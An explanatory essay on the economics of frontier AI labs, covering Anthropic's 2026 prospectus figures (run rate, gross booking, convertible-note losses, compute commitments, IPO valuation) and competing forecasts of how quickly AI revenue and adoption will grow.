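# The Economics of Frontier AI Labs: Revenue, Spending, Valuations and the Pace of Adoption

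## How an AI lab earns, spends and is valued

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable available. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. They earn money by letting people and businesses use their models. Their largest cost is compute, the computing capacity they use to train and run those models. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic grew about as fast as any companies of their size ever have, but they also signed contracts for future compute that far exceed what they earn. People disagree about whether the revenue will arrive in time to pay for those contracts, and understanding the disagreement requires some accounting.

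Anthropic's accounts are the best source on how an AI lab earns, spends and is valued. The company filed a public prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26, 2026, amended it several times in November, and sold its first shares to the public that month. Figures for OpenAI still come largely from press reports, many of them based on unnamed sources.

### What comes in and what goes out

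AI labs sell access to their models in several ways. Individuals and office workers pay a fixed monthly subscription. Developers who build a model into their own software pay by the amount of text it reads and writes. Larger businesses sign contracts, often at a negotiated discount. Labs also sell through the cloud platforms that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to rent out computers. The research firm Sacra lists Amazon's platform, Bedrock, among the places where developers can buy Anthropic's Claude. The mix differs between labs. In a rough estimate on a marketing page, the investment firm InterCapital put the business share of Anthropic's revenue at about 85% in mid-2026 and described OpenAI's revenue as mostly from consumers.

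Unlike most software companies, an AI lab incurs a meaningful cost each time it serves a customer, because running a model to answer a request, called inference, uses compute. A subscriber who asks ten times as many questions costs roughly ten times as much to serve but pays the same fee. Metered customers pay for what they use, but they can stop at short notice.

The other big uses of compute are training, or making a model, and the experiments in which researchers try out methods before committing to a full training run. Labs also pay salaries, a large part of them in shares. Inference costs rise and fall with sales. Labs spend on training and experiments in the hope of later sales, and could cut that spending immediately if they were willing to fall behind their rivals. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, a little over half of its operating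 expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was on course to exceed $15 billion, while its revenue was running at $13 billion a year, according to press reports gathered for Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025).

Analysts use two ratios to compare revenue with these costs. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before research and training. A lab that takes in $100 and spends $40 on inference for paying users has a gross margin of 60%. Compute efficiency, Anthropic's own measure, is revenue divided by the company's total compute cost in the same period, including training. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports a ratio of 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026, based on about $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6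 billion of compute. A lab can have a high gross margin and still lose money if training the next model costs more than the current one brings in.

### Booked revenue and run rate

Booked revenue is payment for service that a company has already delivered. Anthropic books most of its revenue as customers use the models, so a large contract signed in January enters the accounts gradually over the following months. A run rate is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) describes Anthropic's version as usage fees from the last 28 days multiplied by 13, plus one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12.

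The third quarter of 2026 shows how much run rate and actual revenue can differ. Citing the amended prospectus, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic booked $16.956 billion from July through September. (Press reports before the filing had said $16.8 billion.) Four such quarters would total $67.8 billion, but Ehsan calculated a run rate of about $71 billion on September 30. Both numbers can be right because sales rose during the quarter. Suppose, with invented monthly figures, that Anthropic took in $5.4 billion in July, $5.65 billion in August and $5.9 billion in September. Revenue for the quarter would be $16.95 billion, but September's revenue multiplied by twelve would be $70.8 billion.

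The faster a company grows, the wider this gap becomes. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of the year, and its run rate on October 31 was about $81 billion. The booked figure is the better measure of what Anthropic has earned. The run rate is more useful for judging what it might earn over the next year, provided that customers keep spending as they did in the most recent month.

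A run rate multiplies one month's revenue by twelve, but other months may not match it. The software developer Willison (2026) cites an Axios report in which an unnamed consultant described a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' use of Claude. That month's spending would add $6 billion to a run rate. Anthropic cautions investors that its run rate can swing with holidays, that no outside party has verified it, and that it may include payments from customers the company later finds in breach of its rules.

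### The cloud platform's cut

Comparing Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's is also difficult because the two companies book sales through cloud platforms differently. Anthropic books these sales gross, counting the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI books them net, counting only the share the cloud company passes on.

Suppose a business buys $100 of Claude through a cloud platform, the platform keeps $25, and answering the business's requests costs Anthropic $40 in compute. (The $25 and the $40 are invented.) Anthropic books the sale gross, which means it reports $100 of revenue and records the platform's $25 as a sales and marketing cost. If it booked the sale net, it would report $75. Its profit is $35 either way, but gross booking makes its revenue a third larger. Gross booking also raises its gross margin from 47% to 60%, because sales and marketing is not counted as a direct cost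 of serving the customer.

Under the terms in force in June 2026, OpenAI would book about $20 on a $100 sale of its own, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The difference between $100 and $20 exaggerates the effect of bookkeeping, because the $20 also reflects the split OpenAI agreed with its cloud partner.

Accounting rules leave room for reporting revenue either gross or net. The choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Anthropic regards itself as the seller in each transaction and the platform as its agent. OpenAI thinks net revenue is the more accurate figure for its own sales.

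Accounting appears to explain at most part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had claimed in an internal memo that gross booking added about $8 billion to Anthropic's run rate. That is roughly a quarter of the run rate of just over $30 billion that Anthropic announced that month. Dresser had an obvious interest in a high number, but even if the same proportion applied to the $65 billion that Anthropic had reportedly reached by the end of July, the adjustment would be about $17 billion. Axios put the gap between the two companies at $25 billion and also concluded that accounting could not explain all of it.

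### Operating loss, net loss and cash burn

In autumn 2026, some headlines reported that Anthropic had lost $104 billion in nine months and others that it had made a profit, all based on the same filing. The figures for the first half of the year show how that can happen.

| Measure | What it counts | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating result | Revenue minus the costs of running the business | Loss of $0.7 billion |
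| Net result | The operating result plus interest, taxes and changes in the value of what the company owns and owes | Loss of $80.7 billion |
| Free cash flow | Cash from operations minus capital spending | Gain of $3.45 billion |

Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in, not counting money from investors. Anthropic burned no cash in the first half of 2026, because its bank balance would have grown even without new investment.

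The large net loss comes mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, or that turn into shares when an agreed event occurs. Anthropic carries these notes at their current value, so it must record a larger loss as its shares become more valuable, even though it spends no cash. For example, if an investor lends $10 on a note that converts into one share, and the share's value rises to $30, the company records a $20 loss because it now owes the investor something worth $30.

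Anthropic's valuation rose steeply in 2026. Amazon's holding of the notes alone was valued at $42.2 billion in an April filing, based on a value of $380 billion for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). By the end of May, investors valued the company at $965 billion. The accounting charge on financing agreements of this kind made up $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss over the nine months to September 30, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Operating losses in those nine months totaled only about $1.3 billion. Amazon, by contrast, recorded a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion in the second quarter, mostly on its Anthropic stake.

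The charge reflects a real loss to the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company because noteholders receive shares worth far more than they lent. But it doesn't measure whether selling access to Claude is profitable. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the notes as effectively converted already, and the charge should stop once they formally become shares.

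Operating results also need careful reading. In the third quarter Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also publishes an "adjusted" operating income, $2.463 billion for the same quarter, which also excludes pay in shares. Excluding share pay is more questionable, since employees would presumably want cash instead if they did not get shares.

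### Capital spending and purchase commitments

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026 because it mostly rents these assets. When a lab rents, the cloud company buys the chips and records the capital spending in its own accounts.

A lab that rents instead makes purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for future capacity, often whether or not the lab uses it. These commitments reduce profit and cash only later, as the capacity comes into service and the bills fall due. So a lab can report positive cash flow even after committing many years of revenue. Anthropic's commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion in its November 10 filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its customers have made no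 commitments on that scale, and many can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

The distinction between renting and owning computing capacity is becoming less clear. Tully reported that Anthropic now plans to buy the chips itself for some data centers that other companies operate. Chips and related equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost, so Anthropic's capital spending should rise substantially.

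### How a valuation comes about

A company's valuation is its price per share multiplied by its number of shares. For a private company, the price comes from a funding round, in which investors buy new shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. That valuation includes the new money, so the investors paid $65 billion for about 6.7% of the company. The valuation applies the same price per share to the other 93%, although nobody tested whether those shares would have sold at that price.

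A listed company's valuation depends on its share price and on which shares are counted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) calculated two valuations from the share counts in Anthropic's prospectus. At $78 a share, the 13.1 billion shares due to exist after the offering were worth $1.02 trillion. Adding the options and share awards that Anthropic had promised, mainly to staff, brought the figure to $1.24 trillion. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. That implies about 18 billion shares, a broader count than either of Bot Mutiny's. The sale raised roughly $79 billion. A high valuation lets a lab raise more cash while giving up less of the company, though the valuation itself is not money the lab can spend.

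Buyers at such prices are paying mainly for future revenue. Implied growth is the revenue growth a buyer must expect for the current share price to be fair.

### The loop

A lab uses its revenue, and the investment it attracts, to pay for more compute. With more compute, its researchers run more experiments and train better models. Better models do more useful work, so customers pay more for them, and the lab can raise a larger round from investors and cloud companies. You and Bye (2026) call this cycle the compute feedback loop in *An update on AI’s most important number*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

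Some of the money moves back and forth between the same companies. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic, which has agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. Amazon also resells Claude to its customers. Ehsan noted that this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand for cloud computing would exist without the investments.

The loop can also run backwards. If revenue disappoints, investors become warier, the lab buys less compute, and its next model improves less, while the lab must keep making payments under its old contracts. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, estimated that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending commitments.

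Each step of the loop takes time. A data center has to be built before anyone can train a model in it, and researchers need months to turn compute into a better model. The technology then has to spread through firms and households, a process called diffusion. Experts disagree about how long each step takes, and most of all about how long customers need to turn a more capable model into work they will pay for. You and Bye ask whether each new level of capability sets off its own wave of adoption, so that revenue keeps climbing as long as the models improve, or whether the market for frontier AI as a whole fills up and growth slows as it did for earlier technologies. Meanwhile, the compute contracts have set due dates. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, which is almost exactly its run rate on that day.

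## The view that revenue follows capability within a few years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, finds it hard to imagine that AI companies won't be earning trillions of dollars a year before 2030. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on how he arrives at that forecast in *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview. Amodei is much surer about how soon AI will be able to do most intellectual work than about how soon customers will then pay for it.

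### Two exponentials

Amodei expects AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually, can use any software a person at a desk can use, and can interact with the physical world. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a data center". Anthropic publicly predicted that such systems would exist by late 2026 or early 2027.

In the interview, Amodei put the chance of getting there within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He later raised the ten-year figure to 95% or 99%. For a shorter timeline, he told Patel he had only a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

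Amodei sees diffusion as a second exponential that follows the exponential growth in capability. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but he lists mundane obstacles that take time to clear. A large company has to get a new tool past its lawyers and security reviewers, change permissions, and perhaps rewrite an old program that checks code before release. The executives who approve $50 million of spending have to explain the tool to managers two levels down, who then have to roll it out to 3,000 developers.

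He cited Anthropic's own sales as evidence that all this can still happen quickly. They had grown about tenfold a year, from an annual pace of $100 million at the end of 2023 to $9–10 billion at the end of 2025. He expected that growth to slow somewhat in 2026, but he thought a country of geniuses might let revenue already in the hundreds of billions of dollars grow three- to fivefold a year, or even tenfold, which no company has ever done at that size.

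In Amodei's slow scenario, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions. He suspected it would happen sooner. But earlier in the same conversation, he had said the wait between the technology and the trillions could be one or two years, and that he could stretch it to five, though he was skeptical of that. A five-year wait would delay the trillions until 2033, so the 2030 date depends on setting aside a delay he had not ruled out. He also told Patel that a lab can go bankrupt if it buys compute for revenue that comes a year late.

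The industry as a whole is building for something like Amodei's forecast. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that the figure would roughly triple each year, to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. His views on compute and revenue are therefore consistent, but the planned capacity isn't evidence of demand, because companies will build the 2029 data centers only if customers are paying for the earlier ones.

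### Patel's objection

Patel suspected that people blame slow diffusion when the real problem is that the models can't do the job, and he called the diffusion explanation "cope." He argued that an AI model should be easier to take on than a new employee. It can read a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies can share what they know. Once a company has vetted one copy, it can hire a thousand more without the risk that comes with each human candidate. Yet employers constantly recruit people despite the difficulty, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year in wages. If AI could do the same work, Patel reasoned, employers would already be hiring it.

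In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the largest American companies had yet to transform their work with AI because it is hard to get humanlike labor out of language models, not because their managers were stodgy. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to build tools for his show to tidy up transcripts or pick out clips.

In the interview, Patel used his video editors as the example. A new editor spends months learning what Patel and the audience like. A model may do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips on its first day, but Patel has no lasting way to teach it, so it doesn't improve as a person would.

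Amodei responded to the point about diffusion by citing Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. It is the same product for everyone and easy to set up, yet individual developers and startups adopt it many months before large enterprises do. A gap in the model's abilities can't explain that difference, so at least some of the delay is due to diffusion. The argument is sound, and Patel granted that diffusion might slow things slightly. But because Claude Code already works well for its purpose, the example doesn't show how much of the delay in, say, video editing comes from slow buyers and how much from a product that isn't good enough.

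Amodei thought the models might not need the kind of learning Patel had in mind. Training on many tasks gives them skills that carry over to new ones. They can also learn from their context, the material they can take into account at one time. A context of a million tokens (words or parts of words) would take a person days or weeks to read. A coding model that reads a company's whole codebase immediately picks up much of what a new engineer would need six months to learn.

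Patel replied that code is unusual because the codebase is a written record of what an engineer needs to know, and he doubted that many other jobs have such a record. Amodei fell back on arguing that AI companies had a good chance of solving learning on the job within a year or two, and that even if they didn't, existing methods were enough for trillions of dollars of revenue, though he gave no calculation for that figure.

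### Why Patel changed his mind

Nine months later, Patel's timeline was close to Amodei's, and in some respects shorter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on November 13 that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

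AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. In October 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward.

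The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that although AI systems are automating proof, there is little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this, but notes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks AI research depends on them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI lab mostly wants a training recipe that measurably works, even if nobody fully understands it. A machine that can keep trying ideas without tiring and knows the neighboring fields is therefore especially valuable to a lab.

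AI already appears to be speeding up AI research. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic. According to Patel, it found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic reports that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

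Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't be his video editor. But he has changed his mind about how AI will gain the missing abilities. He now expects AI systems doing AI research to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3, released in 2020, from GPT-6, and he expects that progress to produce general abilities, including the ability to learn as people do.

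Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, thinks he skips the hard part. Before a machine can improve a score, someone has to define one that captures what people want and that the machine can't game. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. That seems a reasonable test of learning speed. It is less clear how to measure qualities like an editor's taste, which customers also pay for.

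Patel's two positions together imply that revenue would follow capability even faster than Amodei expects. If companies hold back mainly because the models lack certain abilities, most of the delay should disappear once the models have them. In the February interview, Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real country of geniuses, while Amodei urged caution.

### Tripling every year

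You and Bye start from sales instead of capability. In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined revenue run rate of about $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the size of the world economy. If that revenue tripled every year, it would grow about tenfold every two years and match the size of today's world economy in about six. The table compares this path with a slower one in which revenue doubles each year.

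| August of | Tripling every year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.1 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| 2027 | $0.3 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| 2028 | $0.9 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.7 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 2030 | $8.1 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| 2031 | $24 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| 2032 | $73 trillion | $6.4 trillion |

You and Bye call the calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast. Revenue also differs from a share of the economy, because economic output counts only the value each company adds to what it buys from others. Still, the arithmetic implies that within about six years either growth must slow or AI must reshape the whole economy. Signs of such a change would appear well before then. On the same trend, the top labs' revenue would match that of the largest technology companies in one to two years, and in less than four it would match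 the amount by which the world economy now grows each year.

Amodei's forecast is close to the tripling path, which passes $2 trillion in the first half of 2029. On the doubling path, the two labs reach $1 trillion around the end of 2029 and $2 trillion a year later. Other AI companies' sales would add something to both paths. Even doubling every year would be extraordinary for companies of this size, and revenue would probably still reach the level Amodei forecasts later than he predicts.

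Growth could continue at such a pace if AI adoption comes in successive waves. Sales of a new product usually follow an S-curve, starting slowly, rising steeply and then leveling off once most likely buyers have it. You and Bye picture the waves of AI adoption as S-curves stacked on top of one another. GPT-3 was a niche product that earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised the company's annualized revenue more than tenfold, to $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, set off the next surge around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

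Stacked curves can approximate steady exponential growth only if each new one is much larger than the last. To triple their revenue each year from $100 billion, the labs would have to add $200 billion in annual sales in the first year and another $600 billion in the second. Software can't supply that for long. Patel puts information technology at about 1% of the economy, and well-scoped coding at a small fraction of that. The next curve would have to come from a larger market. The possibilities that You and Bye mention are agents that can take on large projects and the broad automation of white-collar work, but they leave open whether either will arrive before coding revenue levels off.

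You and Bye do think some growth is already secure. If benchmark scores keep rising and combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, they expect that AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if capabilities then stopped improving, because customers would still be catching up with what the models can do. That growth may come too late for some of the labs' contracts, though.

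### From revenue to automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses revenue as a gauge of how close AI is to automating its own development. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, try to date what they call the Automated Coder. This is an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Their revenue method has four steps:

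1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many benchmarks. In August 2026 it stood at 161 and was rising by about 15 points a year.
2. They fit a curve that relates the index to the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points.
3. They guess how much that company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.
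4. They read off the score at which the curve reaches that revenue, and use a larger model of compute and research progress to estimate when AI will get there.

The larger model also includes feedback, so research speeds up and the index rises faster as AI takes over more of the work. It also projects how soon AI could take over the rest of AI research once the Automated Coder arrives.

The result depends heavily on how fast revenue grows. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the estimate used five- to sevenfold annual growth to allow for an expected slowdown. Suppose, for illustration, that the Automated Coder corresponds to the leading company earning ten times its August 2026 revenue. The company would reach that level in about 15 months at sixfold annual growth, or about 25 months at threefold.

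Lifland and colleagues combine revenue with two other methods. One extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and the other, which they trust most of the three, extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers at the labs. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo's overall median forecast for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it comes after October 2070.

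The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed the key numbers for each. They tried to make their guesses before looking at the results, but concede that they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges problems with the revenue curve. One is that a lab can raise its revenue without a better model, for example by devoting more of its compute to customers or charging them a higher margin.

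Before METR added revenue to its approach, its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tested a simplified version and found the conclusions fairly robust. The two main uncertainties METR named were how to measure progress in algorithms and how growth in compute and algorithms translates into the automation of real tasks. Revenue helps somewhat with the second, because customers pay for real tasks rather than benchmark scores.

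In November the group sharply shortened its forecasts, for reasons that had little to do with revenue. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's findings at Anthropic to estimate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was making overall progress there 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by then. They all now think an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In February, Amodei had told Patel that coding models were speeding up work by perhaps 15–20%, compared with 5% six months earlier. The November estimate is much higher, though the two don't measure quite the same thing.

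Anthropic also appears to have built its business around this feedback. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. That wording is Mowshowitz's, and companies have legal reasons to describe their risks in strong terms. But if the summary is right, anyone who buys Anthropic's shares is betting on automated research as well as sales of today's Claude.

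### Customers outside software

Some well-informed people doubt that the capability will come so soon. Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for automating all work is 2040, but AI could still earn trillions in revenue by 2030 by doing only a modest part of the world's work.

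The weakest premise in the case for fast returns is that other customers will buy AI about as quickly as programmers did. Most of the evidence for fast diffusion comes from coding, where a company can test the output, the codebase supplies the context, and many buyers enjoy trying new tools. Amodei is less certain about diffusion than about the technology. He told Patel that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio about 50 years after a vaccine existed. He expects most uses of AI to spread more easily than that.

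Supporters of this view have several replies. Amodei says that training on tasks with checkable answers already makes the models better at other tasks, so progress in coding should carry over to other work. He also says that many large companies find Claude Code so productive that they take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process. Patel goes further, saying that if an established bank or drug company won't use the geniuses, the geniuses can start their own company and compete with it.

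Patel's reply works best in industries that are easy to enter. A new bank needs a license and depositors who trust it, and a new drug company has to run clinical trials. Amodei expects those trials to become much faster, but he still counts them among the reasons revenue could trail the technology by years.

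## The view that adoption takes a decade or more

Amodei expects clinical trials and cautious purchasing departments to cause a delay of a few years. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think such obstacles will determine how fast the whole economy adopts AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to change the economy as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades.

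In a September 2025 post on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. A disappointing new model or a breakthrough therefore shouldn't change anyone's mind about their view.

### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its economic effects into four stages. Narayanan illustrated them in slides for the World Bank:

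1. **Invention.** Researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. **Innovation.** Companies turn the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. **Adoption.** Individuals start using the product and learn what it is good for, perhaps by making simple apps.
4. **Diffusion, or adaptation.** Organizations reorganize their work around the technology, and governments change laws where necessary.

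A different factor limits the speed of each stage. Between invention and innovation, that factor is often safety. A company developing a self-driving car has to test it on real roads to find the failures it needs to learn from. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra said this causes delays because developers have to wait for the data and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that if this holds for most uses of AI, each generation of systems can come only after people have widely deployed the last one. It also gives the counterargument that an AI trained to superhuman skill at coding might acquire general abilities that let it master other fields with little feedback.

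The last stage is the least predictable because it often requires many people to agree. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

Software is a hard test for this view, since programmers face few regulations and adopted AI exceptionally fast. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and checking the result and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced the work of writing code. They cite research on 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. They think better models won't remove the other two parts of the job, because once anyone can delegate a decision to AI, it no longer gives a company an advantage,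 and people move on to harder decisions. Customers, courts and regulators will also still want a human to answer for the product.

The number of releases is a crude measure of output because it misses any increase in their size or quality. Even a 30% gain could support a lot of AI revenue. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year and 30% more releases are worth 30% more to the employer, the company could spend up to $60,000 a year on AI for that engineer before it lost money. The labs charge for the code their models write whether or not anyone releases it, so their sales can grow faster than the benefit to customers, at least until customers check what they are gaining.

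By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were taking rapid AI progress more seriously but had not changed their minds about its effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization to study the bottlenecks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure how close AI is to improving itself. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded in 2025 that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI became able to improve itself.

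They also don't think the bottlenecks are permanent. If AI finds promising drugs faster than anyone can test them, they want to know how to speed up testing, for instance by simulating some tests on computers. They call their view a prescription as well as a prediction, since societies can choose to keep people accountable for what AI does. Their timescale of decades therefore depends partly on politics, which makes it harder to use for forecasting revenue.

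### Dynamos and hidden investment

The best-known precedent is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s. At the end of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and their share did not pass half until around 1920. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s.

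Factory design caused the delay. A steam engine drove a long overhead shaft, and belts carried its power to each machine. Owners built upward to keep the shafts short and placed machines where the shafts could reach them. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. The bigger savings came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter buildings on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and it made no sense to tear down an old one that still worked.

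Steam was also slow to bring economic gains. A history published by the IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830. At first, the industries that used steam were too small to make much difference to the economy as a whole.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added a second explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They argued that statistics understate a new technology's benefits at first, because companies invest in things that statisticians don't count, such as new procedures and staff training.

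A hypothetical company has 100 workers who produce $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its processes around AI. Sales fall to $9 million while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten workers are making something of value. Two years later, all 100 are back at their usual jobs, and the new processes let them produce $12 million. Productivity appears to have risen by a third from its low point, which overstates the improvement because nobody counted the earlier investment. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would have put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

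Because of the J-curve, weak productivity figures don't show whether AI has failed or is about to succeed. They would look the same whether the ten workers had done useful work or wasted their time.

AI labs are in a better position during the dip than the wider economy, because companies redesigning their work around AI are already paying for it. The danger for the labs is that executives lose patience before the gains appear.

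### Software that can help install itself

Unlike the dynamo, AI does not require its users to do any construction. An office worker with a web browser can start the same day, and the model can write the software that connects it to the company's older systems. If electrification was slow because of the rebuilding it required, and AI can do much of the equivalent work for its own adoption, the forty-year precedent may not apply.

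Narayanan and Kapoor accept the first half of this objection. They think diffusion has probably become slightly faster because new capabilities now reach hundreds of millions of people almost at once. But people who have access to a capability may not use it. OpenAI offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, for almost a year before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, yet fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

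That example also suggests that adoption can happen quickly. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that use of thinking models rose dramatically after GPT-5 automated the choice of when to use thinking. The obstacle was an awkward menu, which OpenAI removed with one product update. Some delays that seem to come from slow-changing habits may instead come from unfinished products.

Their reply to the second half is stronger. AI can't change many of the limits on adoption. A model can suggest a diagnosis, but a doctor is still liable for malpractice. Earlier software already automated much of the easy work, and what remains often depends on regulators or on people reaching agreement. As of 2025, OpenAI was sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere put AI to use, presumably because the models couldn't do that work on their own.

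It is less clear whether these limits hold back the labs' revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in fields such as law, faster work can set off an arms race. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to produce more documents, the labs earn revenue from both, even though the clients may get no better or cheaper justice.

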